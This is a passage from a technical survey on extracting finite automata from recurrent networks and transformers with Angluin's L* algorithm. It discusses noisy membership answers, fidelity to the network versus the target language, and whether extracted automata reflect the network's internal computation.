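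The extra states are useful to someone looking for errors. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* describes a method that learns an automaton from a network and then checks it against a stated requirement. If the automaton contains a loop, repeating the loop can turn one misclassified string into a family of other strings the network may misclassify, which may help identify the underlying fault.

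### Later experiments

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, repeated the approach on Tomita's languages and twenty others. For each language, they trained an LSTM and a GRU with 16 hidden units each, and divided the hidden states with flat boundaries, which take less computation. The automata matched 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs perfectly.

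They tested every string of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for languages with three symbols, the same range of lengths as their training data. Two automata with $n$ and $m$ states accept the same language if they agree on every string of up to $n+m-2$ symbols, which is 8 when each has five states. So where the extracted automaton and the target agreed on every tested string, they accept the same language at all lengths. The bound can't be applied to the networks, because nobody knows how many states they have, so the networks may still differ from both on longer strings.

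On the fifth Tomita language, the automata matched both networks perfectly but agreed with the target on only 83% of strings, and half of the strings they accepted were outside the language. A rule that accepts every string of even length, whatever the numbers of 0s and 1s, would get exactly these scores. The networks had probably learned something close to this rule, and the automata reproduced the mistake.

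On (10)*, the automata again matched both networks, but they had four states where the target needs three. Their F1 score against the target was 0.93, the score an automaton gets if it misses one of the language's eight strings of up to 15 symbols and makes no other error. A four-state automaton can make exactly this error only if the string it misses is the empty one. The training strings had between 1 and 15 symbols, so the empty string was unfamiliar. Each network's answer on that one string seems to have added a state to its automaton.

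The automaton can also be closer to the target language than the network is. A GRU trained to accept strings that contain 00 was right on 95% of strings, and its six-state automaton was right on 99%. For a language that requires a 1 in the fifth place from the end, which takes 32 states to recognize, an LSTM was right on 99% of strings, but the 28-state automaton it had yielded when extraction reached the ten-second limit was right on only 68%.

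Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata without membership queries. They recorded a network's hidden states as it read a set of strings, arranged the strings in a tree, and merged points that had the same label and similar hidden states. The resulting automata agreed with the networks 100% of the time on all seven Tomita languages. They have as many states as the target automata, not counting any dead state, which they don't need because they can leave out a transition and reject any string that would use it. For languages this simple, recorded runs are enough to recover the accepting part of the target, so the agreement between L* and the target on this benchmark does not depend on the unfamiliar strings.

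A stronger search for counterexamples can also show that an automaton accepted by an earlier method was wrong. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muskardin and Pill use the proposed automaton, rather than the network's hidden states, to choose test strings. Their code page, *Extracting FSM From RNNs*, reports counterexamples missed by other methods, both with and without access to hidden states.

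da Silva and Yovine tested directly how much depends on the strings that the learner asks about. They worked with a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets of one kind. The method they started from never asks the network about an unbalanced string and records "reject" for it automatically. With this rule, the learner asked 136 queries, built a tree automaton (a DFA's counterpart for nested structures) with two states, and recovered the correct grammar.

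They then let the network answer for unbalanced strings too. The learner queried 12,001 of them, and the network accepted 9,535 (79%), with roughly equal numbers having too many opening and too many closing brackets. The automaton grew to 53 states. The 79% is not an estimate for unbalanced strings in general, because earlier answers influenced which strings the learner tried. The new rule itself did not cause the growth, since the same change added no states on 15 artificial teachers that computed their languages correctly.

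The correct two-state result is almost no evidence of what this transformer learned. Da Silva and Yovine ran the original method on an artificial teacher that accepts every string, and it also returned two states. The automatic "reject" supplied the part of the target language that the network had failed to learn.

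## Can an answer on an unfamiliar string be wrong, and does L* correct it?

The transformer that da Silva and Yovine trained on balanced brackets accepted 9,535 of the unbalanced strings their learner tried. These answers are all correct if membership queries are meant to determine what the network accepts, and all wrong if they are meant to determine which strings are balanced.

An answer can be wrong about the target language only if the language definitely includes or excludes the string. Sometimes it does neither, a problem researchers encountered with human teachers long before they used networks.

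### Queries that people could not answer

Baum devised an algorithm that learns small neural networks from examples and membership queries. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang) reports tests in which the method learned functions far more complicated than the theory covered. When Lang and Baum (1992) tried it on handwritten digits with people answering the queries, it failed. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) explains that the algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Psychologists have found more generally that people rarely agree with themselves about exactly where a concept ends.

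*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) notes that membership queries are rarely used in practice, and that researchers commonly blame the artificial examples. A network makes such queries practical because it answers any of them immediately. But Lang and Baum could tell from the inconsistent human answers that something was wrong with the question. A deterministic network gives the same answer to the same blurred image every time, so its answers don't show whether the image was a blur or a clear 5.

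One response to unreliable answers is to ignore the region where they occur. *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1997) studies a teacher who may answer incorrectly, or reply "don't care", near the boundary between positive and negative examples. It assumes that the learner is never tested on examples from that region, so the final rule may classify them in any way. Under this assumption, the paper shows how to learn some classes of logical formulas and, by extending Baum's algorithm, the intersection of two halfspaces (the points on the correct side of each of two flat boundaries).

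Blum and colleagues' model seems to fit L* with a network as its teacher, but they have no result for automata. Unfamiliar strings also have probability zero, and someone who only wants to classify familiar strings need not care what the automaton does with the rest. In L*, however, a false answer on an unfamiliar string can make the automaton misclassify familiar ones.

### One false answer about (ab)*

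Suppose a network classifies every string correctly for (ab)* except b, which it wrongly accepts. It classifies every prefix of ababab… correctly, so it makes no mistakes on its training data.

L* begins with its usual five queries: ε, a, b, aa and ab. The false "accept" on b leads it to propose the automaton that accepts every string not ending in a. This automaton misclassifies infinitely many strings, including bb and abb, although the network misclassifies only b. If the equivalence query tries only training strings, L* stops and returns this automaton.

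When the network answers equivalence queries exactly, the run continues. The shortest counterexample is bb, which leads L* to add b as a suffix. The network accepts b and ab but rejects bb and abb, so the rows for b and ab now match, and L* merges the two prefixes into one state. The network accepts no continuation of b, so the new automaton accepts no continuation of ab either. It accepts only ε, b and ab, so it rejects abab, a training string that the network classifies correctly.

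The next counterexample is abab, and L* then finds a five-state automaton that accepts exactly the network's language. Three states would be enough for (ab)*, and the other two exist only because the network accepts b.

A single answer on a string of probability zero can therefore change how an unfinished automaton classifies training strings. The same effect, on a larger scale, may explain why the 134-state email automaton agreed with its network on the training strings at a rate close to chance.

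### A teacher who lies finitely often

Angluin and colleagues prove that finite automata remain learnable in polynomial time when some membership answers are false, as long as every equivalence query gets a correct answer. In their model, an adversary chooses which strings to answer falsely. The answers are persistent, so repeating a query gets the same answer. The "table-size" of the falsely answered strings, which is the number of those strings plus the sum of their lengths, is at most $L$. The running time may grow with $L$, the size of the target automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

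Their algorithm, LearnAnyway, runs an ordinary learner such as L* with two changes:

- It keeps a permanent list of all counterexamples with their true labels. Before making a membership query, it checks this list, and if the string is there it uses the listed label.
- When a counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, it discards everything except the list and starts again.

On the network that wrongly accepts b, L* again proposes the automaton that accepts every string not ending in a. This time someone who knows the target answers the equivalence query with b, labeled "reject". The network had answered "accept", so LearnAnyway restarts. In the second run, LearnAnyway takes the answer for b from its list. The other answers are all correct, and L* arrives at the three-state automaton.

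Without the restart, true counterexamples would not be enough to correct the error. Once L* has added b to its prefixes, receiving b as a counterexample again changes nothing, because the cell for b still holds the network's answer, "accept". L* would propose the same automaton indefinitely.

| Source of counterexamples | Result for the network that wrongly accepts b |
|---|---|
| Training strings only | Two states; accepts every string not ending in a |
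| The network itself | Five states; accepts (ab)* and b |
| The target, with plain L* | No result, because L* keeps proposing an automaton that accepts b |
| The target, with LearnAnyway | Three states; accepts exactly (ab)* |

The proof has to show that LearnAnyway eventually stops. Each restart reveals a string that the teacher answered falsely, and LearnAnyway never queries that string again, so it restarts at most once per false answer.

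LearnAnyway cannot get stuck between restarts. Until it finds a contradiction, all the answers it has received since the last restart are correct for some language that matches the target except on a finite set of strings. That language is also regular, and its automaton is only polynomially larger than the target's, so the learner must either find a contradiction or propose that automaton within polynomial time. The only possible counterexamples to that automaton are the exceptions, and each of them contradicts an earlier answer. In the example, this is the five-state automaton, and its only counterexample is b.

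The theorem covers any finite set of wrong answers, regardless of how they arise or whether they follow a pattern. But LearnAnyway corrects one string at a time, so getting the true label of bb does not change how it treats the network's answer on bbb.

This is a serious weakness when the network's errors follow a rule. The one-neuron network with $w=2$ and $u=0$ accepts every string that doesn't end in a. It is wrong on 29 of the 63 strings of up to five symbols, and those 29 strings have a table-size of 152. It is wrong on infinitely many strings overall, so no value of $L$ chosen in advance covers them all. The bound in the theorem applies only to the false answers that occur during one run, and new ones may keep occurring. For the bracket transformer, a learner of this kind might restart thousands of times.

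### Why the same network cannot answer both queries

In extraction, the network that answers the membership queries also labels the counterexamples, so a counterexample can never contradict an earlier membership answer. LearnAnyway would therefore never restart and would behave exactly like L*.

In Angluin and colleagues' model, the equivalence queries are about the target, while the membership queries are about a finite variant of it. If both kinds of query are about the same variant, the learner's task is instead to identify that variant, exceptions included. L* does this when a network answers both kinds of query. It corrects its own wrong guesses about the network, such as the rejection of abab above, but it keeps the network's errors about the target.

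Correcting those errors requires counterexamples labelled by a source other than the network, and the obvious source is labelled data. A held-out test set has true labels, but if it contains only prefixes of ababab…, it can't provide a counterexample to any of the four two-state automata, whatever the target language is.

Labelled data can help when a string is merely rare, such as 25.net for the email network, because a large enough sample would eventually include it as a true counterexample.

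Someone who can write down the target can label any string, as Weiss and colleagues could for all their languages. But that person could also use the target to answer the membership queries, and then L* wouldn't need the network. The division of labour that the theorem requires is therefore most useful when nobody can state the rule but something can still show that a proposed rule is wrong.

Two recent systems work this way, with language models in place of trained acceptors. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) uses L* to learn which prompts belong to a category, such as arithmetic questions. A small language model answers the membership queries, and labelled prompts supply the counterexamples. The finished automaton then classifies prompts without calling the model. In the paper's worked example, no labelled prompt contradicted the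 first automaton, so L* stopped there. The model's answers on odd token sequences, such as a command word on its own, are confirmed only as far as the labelled prompts test them.

*CEDAR* (2026) gets its counterexamples from an agent acting in an environment. A language model answers membership queries about a skill, L* builds an automaton, and the agent follows a shortest path through it to an accepting state. If the agent gets there without achieving its goal, the sequence of steps becomes a counterexample. This can correct the language model's systematic errors, because the environment doesn't share them. But learning ends as soon as an attempt succeeds, so the check covers only the paths the agent has tried. If the automaton wrongly rejects another way of achieving the goal, the error may go undetected.

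*CEDAR* learns with CAPAL, an algorithm from *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. CAPAL is designed for a teacher that may mislabel some strings but always gives the same string the same label, and it still finds the right automaton. Like LearnAnyway, it requires valid counterexamples.

A true counterexample can also lead to more false answers. The original L* adds all the prefixes of a counterexample to its table, so a 50-symbol counterexample over a two-symbol alphabet can add about 100 rows, and the network's answers fill every cell in them. If the counterexample is unlike the training data, most of the new strings the network is asked about probably are too.

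### Errors that look random

L* might leave a network's scattered mistakes out of the automaton even without outside help. The evidence on how often it does so comes from experiments with artificial noise.

If a teacher's errors vary from one query to the next, the learner can ask several times and take the majority answer. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for learning when the same input can produce different outputs, tested on more than 30 realistic targets. A deterministic network never produces such conflicts, so repeating a query gives no new information. Treating several networks, trained from different random starts, as a single teacher would create conflicts where the networks disagree, but not where they share an error.

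Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied errors that stay the same when a query is repeated, which is closer to a network's behaviour. They generated random automata with 20 to 60 states, turned each one into a noisy device, and ran L\* on the device to test whether the learned automaton would be closer to the original than the device was. They used random strings averaging 99 symbols for the equivalence queries and allowed at most 250 rounds. They measured distance as the probability that two machines disagree on a random string, and gain as the device's distance from the original divided by the learned automaton's distance from the original. A gain above 1 means that L\* removed some of the noise.

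Ye and colleagues built the noise in four ways:

- **Flipped labels.** The device reverses the original automaton's answer on each string with a small probability.
- **Changed letters.** The device alters each letter of the string with a small probability before the original automaton reads it.
- **A counter.** The device combines the original automaton's answer with that of a second machine that can count without limit.
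- **A forbidden prefix.** The device answers at random on strings that begin in a forbidden way.

With labels flipped at a rate of 0.001, the device was wrong on about one string in a thousand and the learned automaton on roughly one in 16,000, a gain of about 16. At a rate of 0.01, L* increased the error, since the device was wrong on about 1% of strings and the learned automaton had a distance of 0.126 from the original.

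A tenfold increase in noise has such a large effect because L* needs correct answers throughout its table to recover the original automaton. As a rough calculation, if the table holds 700 different strings, the chance that none has a flipped label is about 50% at the lower noise rate and less than 0.1% at the higher one.

The original automaton must also pass the equivalence query. Under the sampling formula given earlier, with $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, the tenth query draws 993 strings. The original automaton would agree with the device on all of them 37% of the time at the lower rate, but only about once in 22,000 times at the higher one. If they disagree on any string, L* receives a flipped string as a counterexample and adds states to fit it.

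The chance that infinitely many independent random flips follow any given program is zero, and there are only countably many programs, so almost certainly no program can recognise the noisy language. L* therefore has no correct automaton to find, and it must either pass a sampled check by luck or stop at the limit on rounds.

According to Angluin and colleagues, Ron and Rubinfeld showed in 1995 that a different algorithm can learn automata to good accuracy from membership queries, even with high rates of random persistent errors. Their algorithm uses groups of related queries so that the correct answers can outweigh the false ones. L* treats every answer as correct, so one wrong entry in its table can split a state.

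### Errors that follow a rule

L* never removed the errors that came from the counter. These false answers are consistent with each other, so L* treats their pattern as part of the language. A finite automaton can't represent an unlimited counter, but it can count up to a fixed limit, and each extra state lets it reproduce more of the error.

The forbidden prefix gave a modest gain. All strings without the prefix get correct answers, and the answers after the prefix are random, so they contain no rule for L* to copy. But L* still has to make queries on strings that start with the prefix, and it cannot distinguish the random answers from the correct ones, so it may build states to fit some of the random answers.

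None of these designs quite matches the errors of trained networks. If labels were flipped uniformly at a rate of 0.01, the email and digit networks would each have made about 20 errors on their 2,000 test strings. Neither made any, which puts the error rate on such strings below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Extraction found errors on other kinds of strings, and they came in clusters, like the digit network's errors on strings ending in 11.

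Within such a cluster, the answers can look random, as they do in the forbidden-prefix design. But here the network computed all of them with the same weights, so they follow a rule, even if it is too complicated for a small automaton to express.

Changing a letter is similar to a network treating an unfamiliar symbol as a familiar one, as the one-neuron network with $u=-3$ does with c. But the network makes this substitution every time, whereas the letters in the experiment change at random.

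The counter best matches the LSTMs whose counts drift on long strings, because their errors also follow a pattern. If L* queries strings long enough to show the drift, it will not treat the drift as a mistake.

In the (ab)* example, the network's answers after a forbidden prefix follow a simple rule. Strings that start with b or contain aa can never belong to the target, but the one-neuron network with $u=0$ accepts all of them that don't end in a. L* extracts the two-state automaton for this rule. The automaton is as far from the target as the network is, so the gain is 1 on any distribution where the network makes errors. L* did better with the artificial device, whose answers after the prefix were random.

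The experiments of Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud make it possible to work out rough gains for trained networks, because they report how often both the network and the automaton agree with the target. The results go both ways:

| Network and language | Network's errors | Automaton's errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, strings containing 00 | 5% | 1% | about 5 |
| Both networks, even numbers of 0s and 1s | 17% | 17% | 1 |
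| LSTM, a 1 in the fifth place from the end | 1% | 32% | about 0.03 |

The GRU for strings containing 00 comes closest to the encouraging result with flipped labels. The LSTM's low gain comes from the time limit on the extraction, not from errors in the network. All these figures cover short strings of the same lengths as the training data, so they don't show how the gain would change on longer, unfamiliar strings. Ye and colleagues also leave open how L* handles the noise of recurrent networks themselves.

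## Does the automaton describe how the network computes?

The steps in an extracted automaton's diagram may not be the steps the network takes. L* builds the automaton from accept and reject answers alone, and two machines can give the same answer on every string while going through different steps. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, distinguishes prediction fidelity, which is agreement in outputs, from mechanistic fidelity, which is agreement in how the internals respond to the same interventions. Every fidelity figure given so far for an extracted automaton measures prediction fidelity.

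### The same language from different steps

Two small recurrent machines, Flag and Tally, both recognise the even-a language. Flag keeps one number $h$, which starts at 1. Reading an a changes $h$ to $\tanh(-3h)$, reading a b changes it to $\tanh(3h)$, and Flag accepts if $h > 0$. Tally keeps a count $c$, which starts at 0. It adds 1 for each a, ignores each b, and accepts if $\cos(\pi c) > 0$, which holds when $c$ is even.

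In exact arithmetic, both machines accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's. L* therefore fills in identical tables for them and returns the same two-state automaton, and it cannot distinguish them by making more queries.

The two-state diagram describes Flag well because Flag's number stays close to 0.995 or −0.995. It describes Tally poorly, because Tally has a different hidden number for every count and never returns to an earlier one. Suppose we move Flag's number 0.2 towards zero after each of three symbols. The next symbol brings its absolute value from 0.795 back to about 0.983, so the answer doesn't change. If we instead add 0.2 to Tally's count three times, the count ends 0.6 too high, and Tally gives the wrong answer on every string.

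### What unfamiliar strings can show about the steps

Membership queries can still rule out mechanisms, which is the best reason to query the network on unfamiliar strings. If two rules agree on the whole training support, their outputs can differ only on strings outside it.

For the one-neuron networks trained on prefixes of ababab…, an unfamiliar string reveals the rule each network uses on its training strings. The network with $w=2$ and $u=0$ uses only the current symbol, and the one with $w=0$ and $u=-3$ uses only its previous state. They agree on every training string, with hidden states only about 0.03 apart, but they give different answers on the unfamiliar string b. Those answers reflect a difference in how the networks compute that is also present at every step of a training string.

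The network with $w=1$ and $u=-2$ is evidence against the claim that the automaton describes how a network computes. It uses both the symbol and the previous state, which never conflict on training strings. They do conflict on b and aa, which take the hidden state to values far from those that any training string produces. The even-length automaton that L* proposes records which contribution outweighs the other in a conflict that does not occur in normal operation.

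We can check this by removing one contribution at a time while the networks read only training strings:

| Network | Without the symbol's contribution | Without the previous state's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $w=2,\ u=0$ | Rejects every non-empty string | No answer changes |
| $w=0,\ u=-3$ | No answer changes | Rejects every non-empty string |
| $w=1,\ u=-2$ | No answer changes | No answer changes |

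The last network uses two rules that each give correct answers, one based on whether the string's length is even and the other on its last symbol. Neither rule's automaton describes how the network computes, but L* can propose only one automaton at a time.

The table also weakens the case for unfamiliar queries. Someone who sees only outputs can't separate such rules without them, but someone with access to the network's internals can do so on familiar strings by removing a contribution. However, this can set the hidden state to 0, a value that never occurred in training.

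### Simplified models outside the training data

A description that fits a network on familiar inputs can fail on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests how often this happens with simplifications researchers use to explain transformers.

Their main task was predicting the next bracket in balanced sequences with 20 bracket types, nested at most ten deep. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences and scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The transformers were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

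Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, where each position looks back for its partner by comparing its "query" vector with the "key" vectors of earlier positions. They did this in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences.
- They replaced each vector with the nearest of a few cluster centres, which they computed from the same sequences.
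- They gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position, which requires no data.

With only four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often differed on new patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect. With eight directions, it failed on certain sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The single-position version matched the original everywhere except on deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone studying these simplified models would have underestimated the transformer's accuracy from the first two and overestimated it from the third.

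The simplified vectors kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. Knowing odd or even is enough for most familiar sequences, because matching brackets always have depths of the same parity.

For the second task, predicting the next character of code, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on those words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for an unseen language. However, agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the context also indicate which bracket comes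 next.

The clustering method resembles the division into regions that Weiss and colleagues use for equivalence queries. L*'s own automaton has the opposite bias, toward unfamiliar strings, because most of the answers it has to fit are about them. The 134-state email automaton, for example, fit those answers but did worse on familiar strings.

Later work has found that mechanisms, too, can differ from one kind of input to another. Much of it concerns circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that carry out a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how well circuits found on one version of a task account for GPT-2's behaviour on other versions. The task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. A circuit found on sentences with two people, which kept 5% of the connections, scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences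 and −0.62 on sentences with three. If 1 stands for a perfect match, as it usually does, this circuit explained little even on the sentences it was found on.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found in three case studies that whether a model applies the same circuit across subtasks can predict how well it generalises, including to longer inputs. This suggests comparing a network's internals on familiar strings with its internals on the strings L* queries.

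Such comparisons are still uncommon. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that many claims about language models come from studying a replacement network, which is easier to interpret and stands in for part of the original, and that researchers have barely tested whether those claims hold on inputs designed to break them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of such replacements among the field's open problems and treats the early extraction of automata from recurrent networks as a forerunner of today's work on circuits.

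### Does the observer create the states?

An older objection, raised in Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994), is to methods that cut a recurrent network's hidden space into regions and treat each region as a state. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if every future input gives the same result from both. The points in a region are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

Kolen demonstrated the problem with a network of three units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. At first all the points gave A, and one step later they all gave B. After 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread across the whole range of states the network visits. A network of this kind eventually sends points from one region to several others, however small the regions are. The extracted machine then appears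 to move at random, although the network is deterministic.

The one-neuron network with $w=1$ and $u=-2$ shows a mild form of this. It accepts both ba and babaa, which take its hidden state to 0.480 and 0.527. One more b takes these to 0.040 and −0.054, so it accepts bab but rejects babaab. A single region covering 0.45 to 0.55 would therefore need transitions on b to two different automaton states.

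Kolen's objection applies less to L* than to the methods he had in mind. L* merges two prefixes when no continuation it has tried separates them, which is a finite version of the definition he insists on. Weiss and colleagues' method uses regions only to guide the search for counterexamples. But if nearby hidden states keep separating, there may still be no small automaton to find, and L* will keep adding states until it runs out of time or the search misses the remaining differences.

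Kolen also argues that the observer's choice of outputs can change the kind of language a system appears to produce. He imagines a point moving round a circle at constant speed while an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. Such runs, collected from points moving at many different speeds, form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same points produce a more complex, context-sensitive language.

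This example is a weaker objection than it seems when the system is a trained acceptor. The complexity appears only when we pool points with many different speeds, whereas L* always studies a single network. A single point produces at most three different sentences of r's and l's. The network's classifier also fixes the boundary between accept and reject, so the observer cannot redraw it.

The same freedom exists when researchers choose a cut-off themselves, as Weiss and colleagues did for acceptors built from next-symbol predictors. In the one-neuron network, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.05 would change bab from accepted to rejected. No training answer would change, because the neuron's value ends near 1 or −1 on every training string.

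Kolen also says his objections don't matter if someone trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then throws the network away, because its internal dynamics may then be irrelevant.

### When hidden states have to follow the automaton

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must have hidden states organised like the states of the smallest automaton for that computation.

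*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on recurrent networks and automata, gives the conditions in detail. The theorem applies to robust computations, roughly those that survive small disturbances to the hidden state. Each automaton state $q_j$ must have its own region $X_j$ of hidden space. The regions are closed, do not overlap, and have a nonempty interior, so they cannot be isolated points. If the automaton moves from $q_j$ to $q_i$ on the symbol σ, then

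$$f_\sigma(X_j) \subseteq X_i,$$

where $f_\sigma$ is the network's update on σ. Reading σ from anywhere in the first region must lead into the second.

We can test this condition directly on the one-neuron networks. Let High be the interval from 0.9 to 1 and Low the interval from −1 to −0.9. Every network starts at 1, which is in High. The table shows where each symbol leads from each region.

| Network | a from High (used in training) | b from Low (used in training) | b from High | a from Low |
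|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=2,\ u=0$ | −0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 |
| $w=0,\ u=-3$ | −0.995 to −0.991 | 0.991 to 0.995 | −0.995 to −0.991 | 0.991 to 0.995 |
| $w=1,\ u=-2$ | −0.995 to −0.993 | 0.993 to 0.995 | −0.762 to −0.664 | 0.664 to 0.762 |

For the first two networks, all four transitions land inside a region. These four interval checks prove that each network computes its two-state automaton on strings of every length, which no finite number of membership queries could prove.

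In the third network, the two transitions that occur in the training strings land well inside the regions, and the other two land outside both regions. Only half of its two-state diagram therefore corresponds to a stable arrangement of hidden states, although L* draws all four arrows the same way.

Casey's theorem supports reading an extracted automaton as a mechanism only under its assumptions. One is that the network already performs the finite-state computation on every string, which membership answers cannot establish. The theorem does not cover Tally, because small pushes to Tally's count add up until the answer changes. A network that robustly recognises (ab)* must have a region for the Dead state, according to the theorem, but training on prefixes of ababab… never visits such a region and does nothing to make the network form one.

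The correspondence is also partly a matter of definition. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that a state's region can be defined as all the points from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton does from that state. A region can therefore contain several separate clusters. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, for example, many distinct hidden states reduced to two only after minimisation. The theorem also doesn't specify how the network gets from one region to another.

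### Changing a hidden state and watching the output

Matching hidden states to automaton states shows that the network has information about the automaton's state, and an intervention can test whether the network uses that information. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes several kinds of intervention, such as setting a unit to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler formula, and patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. If the network follows the automaton, patching in the activation for another state should make the network continue as the automaton does from that state.

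We learn nothing from copying the entire hidden state of a recurrent acceptor that we couldn't learn from a membership query. Suppose the network has read $u$, and we replace its hidden state with the one it reaches after $v$. If it then reads $w$, it gives the same answer as on $vw$, because the hidden state is all it carries forward. The string $vw$ can also be unfamiliar. For example, if the network has just read ab in a training string, and we replace its state with the one it reaches after a, then reading the next a of the training string gives its answer on aa.

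Changing only part of the hidden state is more informative. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes such a test on recurrent networks that control an agent in a navigation task. In a normal episode, the hidden state most often took about 250 steps to settle. When the researchers started a new episode with an already settled state, this fell to about 50 steps, and it stayed there when they kept only the directions that a correlation analysis had identified and randomised the rest. Those directions therefore held nearly everything the network needed for the task.

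The analogous experiment for an automaton would be to find the directions in the hidden state that distinguish Start from Open, change only those, and check whether the network continues as the automaton does from the other state. If it does, the states in the diagram correspond to something the network uses. The experiment should use familiar strings where possible, since a partial change can produce a hidden state that no string reaches.

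Even a perfect match between a network and a proposed algorithm can be uninformative if the researcher has too much freedom in how to match them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied interchange interventions, which make the same swap in both and count how often the outputs agree. To make the swap, the researcher needs an alignment map, a function that locates the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions.

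Two of the assumptions help explain why. If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activation and run the algorithm itself. If every output has some activation that makes the later layers produce it, the map can then select an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

In their experiments, complex maps reached 100% agreement on language models with random weights, and also worked on small trained models that could not do the task. Perfect agreement required simpler maps as training went on, so a map's simplicity may provide some evidence even where agreement alone provides none.

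This is a modern form of Kolen's complaint that the observer supplies the states. The test on the one-neuron networks largely avoids this problem, because the map there only checks whether one number is above 0.9 or below −0.9. A map from the hidden space of a large network could much more easily carry out the automaton's computation itself.

### Transformers and their states

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates from one symbol to the next, so an automaton extracted from it cannot be a literal record of such updates. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that the depth of a feedforward model limits how far it can track a changing state, and that arbitrary state dynamics of the form $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ require recurrence.

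In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene used L* to extract Moore machines, which are automata with a label on every state, from one-layer transformers. They matched the states to regions of the activations just before the output layer. They view the transformer as mapping the full string directly to the state where the automaton would end. Another group trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that this automaton's states match the recurrent network's hidden states instead of the transformer's.

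The networks were trained on strings of 32 symbols and tested on strings of 100. For six languages, L* usually recovered the exact target machine. On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, but L* still returned the exact parity machine from two of the three. On average across all three, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of the last ten positions of the test strings, which is chance for a two-state task. L* had stopped after finding a machine that described the transformers correctly on short strings.

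Their experiment that trained only on accepted strings used the same language as the (ab)* example, written with 0 and 1. The language has only one string of each even length, so if the training strings again had 32 symbols, all 10,000 were copies of one string. The transformers got none of the last ten positions right on long test strings, which included rejected ones. The extracted machines lacked the dead state and agreed with the transformers on all of those positions. Here the answers to unfamiliar queries accurately showed what the transformers would do, including their failure. But the evidence consists of matched activations and matching outputs, so it shows little about the steps in between.

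In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) prove that a recurrent network can compute the output of one attention layer exactly by keeping two running totals, one for the weighted sum and one for the weights. They then fit a weighted automaton, in which transitions carry numbers, to the recurrent network's outputs. Their method fills a table like L*'s observation table, but the cells hold numbers, and every string up to a chosen length serves as both a prefix and a suffix. With two symbols and a limit of five, the table has 3,969 cells and covers all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, whether or not they resemble the training data.

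The recurrence reproduces the attention layer's output but not its steps. Every running total, even the first, depends on the query vector of the last symbol. When another symbol is added, the query changes and the totals have to be computed again from the beginning, so the transformer doesn't carry them forward as a state.

The most direct evidence about the steps a network computes comes from tasks where a transformer must track a state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a sequence of reorderings of three or five objects and report the order after each one. For three objects, an automaton needs only six states, one for each order.

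Li and colleagues predicted what several possible algorithms would look like inside a network and compared those predictions with the models. In one test, they changed the first reordering in a sequence, then copied activations from the unchanged run into the changed one, layer by layer, and measured how much this restored the original answer. They also trained small classifiers to predict the current order from the activations.

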